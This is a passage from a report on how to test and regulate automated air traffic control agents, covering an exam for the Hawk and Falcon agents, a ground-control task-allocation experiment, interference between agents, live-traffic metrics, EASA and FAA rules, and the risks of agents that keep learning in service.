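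Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the team withholds the three final exercises, as the college does with trainees. Each final exercise lasts 30 minutes. An instructor watches, grades each skill on a four-point scale and writes a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and marks each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, a candidate must be satisfactory in every skill. There is no numerical pass mark, so the assessor can overlook a small slip but fail a candidate who repeats a fault in technique.

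The exercises run in the project's simulator. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes how the simulator represents the real airspace that the London control centre manages, and *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) covers the checks on its accuracy. For the exam, the team took instructions that real trainees had given on the college's simulator, replayed them in the project's simulator, and compared the resulting flights. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a mile. In each exercise, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of the college's version, and the team checked the others by hand.

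The candidates were Hawk and Falcon, the rule-based and optimising agents that controllers watched in the study by Procter and colleagues. Neither agent learns. In the table, a pass means the assessor marked the skill satisfactory.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
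| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The assessor reported no loss of separation for either agent, so a score that counted only such losses would have given both full marks. But trainees have to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even without further communication. Suppose aircraft A has to climb through B's height. A careful controller stops A 1,000 feet below B until the two have passed. An agent might clear A to climb all the way because it predicts that A will pass 6 miles behind B. That works unless the wind changes or the pilot is slow to respond. For Hawk, the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

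The developers also learned from the written reports what to fix. In January, Hawk missed the agreed exit height three times. The developers gave exit heights more priority, and in August every aircraft met them. The improvement may be partly specific to the exam, since the team seems to have used the same three exercises both times. Falcon had passed coordination from the start because its designers had made the exit conditions a fixed requirement.

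Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors agree with one another by having at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between instructors was 0.59, far above chance, and the instructors were as consistent about agents as about people. A borderline agent could still do well with one instructor and badly with another, which is a good reason to have a separate assessor.

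The exam tests whether an agent can do the job alone, so it leaves interference almost untested. No controller shared the sector with the agent. The team left out communication and human factors, and the agents sent their instructions directly to the simulator, not by radio. The team also fixed agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance and excluded resolving conflicts with those sectors. The instructors considered whether aircraft left in a suitable position for the next sector, but nobody there had to handle them. Carvell and colleagues plan to develop reward functions from the instructors' feedback, then have experts judge how the resulting agents behave.

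### The AFAR testbed

An older and much smaller experiment did put controllers and agents on the same job. Schurr, Good and colleagues (2010), in *A Testbed for Investigating Task Allocation Strategies*, simulated ground control at Dallas/Fort Worth, where controllers direct aircraft between runways and gates. Each half-hour run had about two dozen aircraft. An automated agent could take over some tasks, such as giving an aircraft its taxi route.

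The experiment compared two ways of dividing tasks between the human and the agent. One assigned them in a fixed rotation. The other revised the division as the situation changed, based on the quality and cost of each assignment, the lateness of each task and a penalty for switching tasks between the two.

Two experienced controllers did four runs each and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six scales. With the flexible division, ratings fell on five scales, including effort (from 57.5 to 36.3) and frustration (from 25 to 6.3). But the overall workload score rose from 49 to 55. None of the differences was statistically significant.

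The sixth scale, performance, may explain the contradiction. Its average rose from 80 to 91, and on the standard form a high mark means *poor* performance. Both controllers said they preferred the flexible division, so they may have misread the scale and given high marks for work they thought was good. Either way, the abstract's claim of a "marked qualitative improvement" rests on the two controllers' comments.

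Both versions included an agent, so the comparison is about how to divide the work, not whether the agent helped. Testing for interference would also require runs without the agent and at least two adjoining sectors, each with its own controller. The neighbouring controller's workload would matter as much as the assisted controller's. Schurr and colleagues note that accuracy and completion time, the usual measures for individuals, often don't show how well people and automation work together.

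Such a trial would also need many more people. Suppose the agent's effect on the workload score varies between controllers with a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 5 points, the trial would need about 125 controllers, and for a change of 10 points, a little over 30. MAHALO, the European study of personalised advice, had 34 controllers.

### Agents that pass alone and fail together

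Suppose six busy sectors surround a quiet one that has room for 4 more aircraft. Each busy sector has an agent that reroutes 3 flights through the quiet sector whenever its own is full. Every agent passes when tested alone. But if a storm fills all six busy sectors at once, the agents send 18 flights into the quiet sector and put it 14 over its limit. The agents can cause this without being faulty, just by acting on the same forecast.

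A designer should therefore test each agent by removing it from the full team, as well as by running it alone. In this example, an agent running alone adds nothing to the squared congestion penalty, but removing one of the six agents lowers the penalty from 196 to 121. As with the partitioning program RUBI, recording how every other party's score changes also shows whom the agent hinders. With 20 agents, the removal test takes 21 simulations per traffic scenario, one with the full team and 20 with one agent removed.

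Some effects appear only when two agents are removed together. If two agents cover for each other, removing either one changes little, but removing both could be disastrous. Testing every pair among 20 agents takes another 190 simulations, which is still much less work than a trial with people. The simulations should use traffic as heavy as the agents will face in service, because the simulated pilots in the earlier study by Yildiz and colleagues lost separation far more often as the airspace filled up.

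### What to measure in live traffic

Delay is the easiest result to publish, but like SMART's early figures, it leaves out the work an agent creates for others. An operator should record at least four other things.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Radio calls per aircraft and controllers' own ratings, in neighbouring sectors too | The agent's sector gets easier because the next one gets harder |
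| Overrides | Suggestions that people reject or change, and how busy they were | People may accept advice because they have no time to check it |
| Reversed instructions | Orders that anyone cancels or contradicts within, say, ten minutes, counted for each person who receives them | An agent can avoid reversals by sticking to a bad plan |
| Withdrawal | Delay, overloads and workload while the agent is off | Traffic may get worse because people are out of practice |

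A low override rate is especially hard to interpret, because controllers may be accepting suggestions without checking them. One way to test for this is to mix some bad suggestions into simulator training. If controllers accept 95% of the good suggestions and 20% of the bad ones, they are checking the advice. If they also accept 90% of the bad ones, their low override rate in live traffic is no evidence that the advice is good.

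Testing an agent by switching it off requires a record of the cost before it was installed. In the earlier example of controllers who adapted to an agent, the cost was 125 before installation and 140 with the agent running, but it would be 500 if the agent stopped holding aircraft. Someone who switched the agent off for a day would conclude that it saves 360 points, when it has made matters 15 points worse. Regular switch-offs from the beginning would expose this, because the cost without the agent would rise each time. They would also keep people in practice. Such switch-offs are reasonable for an agent that plans traffic flow, because people can manage without it at short notice, but not for one that keeps aircraft apart.

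The operator should choose at random the days on which the agent runs. If managers turn it on only in bad weather, it will appear to cause delays. The operator should also switch it on or off across the whole affected region at once, because an agent in one sector changes the traffic in the next. The FAA extended SMART nationwide within two months, so it no longer has other centres to use as a comparison, but it can still compare days with and without SMART.

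### What regulators require

Neither the European nor the American aviation regulator has finished writing rules for learning systems that assist controllers. Their general safety rules still apply.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them as a team. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the rules include guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that responses to them were still pending. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

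In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into levels by its relationship with the user. A program that suggests miles in trail would probably be Level 1 (assistance). If it set the spacing itself under a traffic manager's oversight, it would be Level 2. At Level 3, people have little or no part in decisions as they happen. EASA's June 2026 draft guidance extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning.

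EASA also suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong, how people can override the system and recover, and how the operator will notice if performance declines after deployment. It says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It would let some tools skip formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output, but a manager who approves sixty reroutes an hour does not meet that standard.

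The American document, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, is a plan rather than a set of requirements. The agency expects to rely where it can on existing rules, which require a designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures do not create unacceptable risk. The roadmap covers aircraft and related systems but explicitly excludes AI for the efficient use of airspace, so it would not cover an agent at a fix. For such an agent, the nearest American requirement is the White House memorandum on high-impact AI that lawmakers cited in their letter about SMART.

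The FAA also wants people to treat problems between humans and automation as human factors problems, unless AI adds a new risk. This makes sense for confusing displays, which aviation has decades of experience with, but less sense for conflicting objectives. If an agent's reward leaves out the controller's workload, better training or a clearer screen will not correct the reward.

Even for aircraft, it is uncertain how to certify machine learning with confidence, according to *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report.

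### Agents that keep learning after deployment

The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. A company may collect data in service and use it to train a new version of a learned system, but each version must go through safety assurance. The FAA regards systems that learn in service as a research topic and suggests they may need new regulations, such as continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

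A safety record is stronger evidence about a fixed agent than about one that keeps learning. If a fixed agent works 1,000 comparable shifts without a serious overload, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious overloads is below about 3 in 1,000 shifts. An agent that updates itself after every shift has only one shift of evidence for its current version. The older evidence is still relevant if the versions behave alike, but someone has to show that they do.

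A small update to an agent's estimates can change its behaviour a lot. Suppose an agent's estimates are −48 for 20 miles in trail and −48.5 for 30 miles, so it normally orders 20. On one stormy afternoon, it receives a reward of −60. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for 20 miles falls by 1.2 to −49.2, and the agent starts ordering 30 miles, which cuts the flow through the fix by a third.

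Tumer asked for methods that guarantee that agents will learn the right behaviour and stay within safety bounds while learning. Designers can come much closer to guaranteeing the safety bounds, because a separate program can check every order against fixed rules, such as a cap on spacing, and block any that breaks them, whatever the agent has learned. This guarantee depends on the rules being right and on aircraft and controllers carrying out the orders as expected. The rules must also limit what the agents do in combination. In the example of the quiet sector, a limit of 3 reroutes per agent would still let six agents send 18 flights into a sector with room for 4.

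No comparable check can guarantee that agents will learn the right behaviour while traffic, people and other agents keep changing. For now, it is safer to keep the agent fixed while it is in service, train the next version on recorded traffic, and compare the two in a simulator before replacing the old one. The agent would adapt to a new traffic pattern weeks late, but this is usually acceptable for flow management because traffic managers can step in meanwhile.
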